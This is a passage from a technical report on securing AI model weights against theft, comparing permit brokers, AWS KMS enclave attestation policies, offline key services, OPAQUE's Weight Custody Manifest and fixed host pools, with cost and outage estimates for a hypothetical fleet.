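False alarms also become more disruptive, because they turn into failed loads. The hypothetical fleet's 30 unmatched legitimate loads a day would all fail, and one of them might be an engineer's attempt to restore the service during an outage. The developer could first run the broker in a mode that reports missing permits but still releases the key, and start enforcing permits once legitimate loads rarely lack them.

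If a permit is single-use and the network loses the broker's reply, the enclave has a used permit and no key. The broker can safely resend the same encrypted reply, because only the enclave that made the first request can read it.

### When the permit system is down

Copies of the model that are already running don't need the permit system, because they have the weights in memory, but a copy that crashes needs it to restart. The hypothetical fleet's 6,000 inference hosts each restart 0.3 times a day on average, so a four-hour outage of the permit system would put about 300 of them, or 5%, out of service.

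An outage during the morning rise in demand would be worse. At night, 2,400 inference hosts do other work, and each needs a key when it returns to inference. Without those keys, the service would have only 3,600 hosts at peak demand instead of 6,000. With four training restarts a day, there is also about an even chance that at least one falls within a four-hour outage, which would leave all 3,000 training hosts idle until the permit system recovered.

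Using several brokers is a safer way to keep the service running during an outage than releasing keys without permits, which would let an intruder get a key by causing an outage. The brokers must share their record of used serial numbers, or a permit could work once at each broker. The scheduler could also issue some permits in advance, but somebody would then have longer to misuse them. As a last resort, two people could release a key by hand and record the reason, and the security team would check every such release afterwards.

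### AWS policies that require approved software

Key policies provide part of this protection without a broker. AWS gives an example that lets one role decrypt data only if the enclave's measurements match a list. Four of these measurements matter most for weight keys:

| Measurement | What it identifies | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| PCR0 | The enclave's program image | The same image passes on any host |
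| PCR3 | The host's role | Every host with that role passes |
| PCR4 | The host's instance ID | Each new host needs a policy change |
| PCR8 | The certificate that signed the image | Old images with the same certificate pass |

According to Prowler's *KMS enclave key attestation binds a specific deployment context*, a policy that checks only the image would accept that image running on an intruder's own machine. The intruder would still need AWS credentials with access to the key. In AWS's standard setup, the host supplies those credentials to the enclave, so an intruder on the host could get them.

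AWS recommends combining PCR3 and PCR8, because that policy keeps working when the developer updates the program or replaces a host. Trail of Bits prefers PCR0, which accepts only one exact version, but considers PCR8 a reasonable alternative. With PCR0, someone must edit the policy for every new version of the loader, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone who can edit the policy can in effect decrypt the model. PCR8 requires fewer edits, but it still accepts old, flawed versions until the developer changes the certificate.

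A developer could forbid all edits to the policy. Trail of Bits warns that this makes bug fixes difficult, and that key owners can still ask AWS support to restore the default policy.

AWS's example policy for whole instances also checks a role and boot measurements. None of these policies contains a job number or a start time, so an approved loader with the usual role on host B would get the key at 03:12 unless the policy also listed the permitted hosts.

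### Keeping the key service offline

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest "controlled availability" for particularly risky models. The key service stays disconnected by default, and a person or a program connects it only when the inference service needs to decrypt the weights. This works like a matching window that the developer enforces in advance.

Disconnecting the key service between loads helps more when the model loads less often. If a research model loads twice a week and the service is connected for ten minutes each time, a thief has 20 minutes a week to request the key, or 0.2% of the time. On a fleet with 21 releases a minute, the service would never be offline. Even for the research model, the developer has to count the releases during each ten-minute connection.

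A customer can disable a master key between loads but can't unplug the cloud provider's key service. Trail of Bits notes that changes to keys take time to spread through AWS's systems. A job might therefore have to wait after the customer enables the key, and the key might keep working briefly after the customer disables it.

Connecting the service by hand adds human approval to every load, but a model that crashes at 03:00 stays down until someone is awake to reconnect the service. Automatic connection avoids this delay but gives an intruder a new target, the program that makes the connection.

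### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification for releasing model keys to approved software. It is mainly for model builders whose customers run the model on their own hardware. The Agentic AI Foundation article *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, explains the design.

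The manifest identifies a model's weights and lists measurements of the software that may unlock them. The builder and a custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign it. When a machine requests the key, the broker issues a single-use challenge, and the machine returns an attestation tied to the challenge and to a temporary public key. The broker checks the evidence, including GPU evidence if the policy requires it, and encrypts the model key so only that machine can read it. Unlike with AWS's key service, an intruder who intercepts the attestation can't use it for another request.

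The broker must also decide in advance which manifests to trust. Otherwise a caller could write a permissive policy, sign it correctly and present it with the request. A permit broker should likewise accept permits only from signers it already knows.

The checks Siddique describes cover the software, the hardware and the freshness of the evidence. They don't include a schedule, so an approved machine could still get the key at 03:12 without a job. A developer would have to add the permit as a further condition.

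Unlike a loading permit, the manifest's authorisation has to be renewed while the model is running. If a machine misses a renewal, it must stop serving and wipe its key. This lets the builder withdraw access, and it lets reconciliation detect machines that renew after their scheduled jobs have ended. But it also makes outages more serious. With hourly renewals, a two-hour broker outage would stop every copy of the model, while under a permit system that checked only new loads, the hypothetical fleet would lose about 2.5% of its inference hosts.

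OPAQUE supplies 91 test cases covering manifest signatures, release decisions, control of the key while the model runs, and the origins of derived models. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that 32 belong to the first of four levels, 37 to the second, 12 to the third and 10 to the fourth. The reference software passes all 91, which shows that the logic works on synthetic evidence, but the tests don't cover GPU cryptographic verification.

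The public demonstration is even more limited because it runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestations and a placeholder key. In Siddique's run, the broker released the key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. OPAQUE also reports running the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers. These results suggest that the design works on real hardware, but they come from the company that created it and provide little evidence of how it would handle 3,000 hosts requesting keys within ten minutes.

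Siddique acknowledges that approved software isn't necessarily safe, because a program with an approved function for exporting weights still has that function after attestation. Pogorelec points out that if an attacker extracts a chip's signing key, the broker can't tell the attacker's signatures from genuine ones. Permits would help against this attack, because the attacker would also need an unused permit for the right host and model.

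The four approaches compare as follows:

| Approach | Checks the software | Checks the host | Checks the job | Prevents reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS key policy | Yes | If it lists instance IDs | No | No |
| Offline key service | Only with a suitable policy | Only with a suitable policy | If a person checks before connecting it | No, but limits the time |
| Weight Custody Manifest | Yes | Checks for approved hardware | No | Yes |
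| Permit with attestation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Separate keys for each model and fleet

Several simpler changes would make illegitimate releases easier to notice, with or without permits. The first is to give every model its own master key on each fleet. If 0.1% of legitimate releases match no job, a sensitive model that loads 100 times a day would cause one false alert every ten days, which is few enough for the security team to investigate each one thoroughly.

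The burden is mostly administrative. With 20 models on three fleets, the developer has 60 master keys and 60 policies to maintain, and a mistake in any of them could block a legitimate load or leave a route open to a thief.

The developer can encrypt the weights once and wrap the data key separately for each fleet. This takes almost no extra storage, but a data key stolen from the research fleet would also open the copy used by the chat service. Separate data keys prevent that but require another two-terabyte encrypted copy per fleet. They also reduce the amount of data encrypted with any one key, which helps because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note, weights are large enough to exceed a cipher's safe limit if a developer reuses a key too often.

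### A wrapped data key for each job

Wrapping the data key for each job puts the job number in the key log but adds work to every launch. If each new inference copy counts as a job, the key service has to wrap and then unwrap a key for each one, which roughly doubles the requests for copies that run on one host.

The wrapped copy also doesn't expire when the job ends. If a thief used it a month later, reconciliation would catch the old job number, but only after the key service had released the key.

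A developer that builds a permit broker gains little from this method. The broker already encrypts the data key separately for each load, in a form that only one enclave can read, and can log the job number itself. It also avoids giving the launching program access to ReEncrypt.

### Fixed pools of hosts

A developer could reserve a fixed group of hosts for its most sensitive models. A key policy could then allow only those hosts' PCR4 values, and the security team could closely monitor the group's outgoing traffic. Replacing a broken host would require a policy change, because AWS assigns the new instance ID only at launch.

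The main expense is idle hardware. A fixed pool large enough for peak load at DeepSeek's inference service would leave about 51 of its 278 hosts (18%) idle on average. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the idle hosts would cost about $7 million a year, compared with $550,000 for analysts to check all 30 of the hypothetical fleet's daily false alerts.

A fixed pool therefore seems a poor choice for a large chat service. It makes more sense for an unreleased model that needs 20 hosts all the time, where two spare hosts would cost about $280,000 a year at the same rate.
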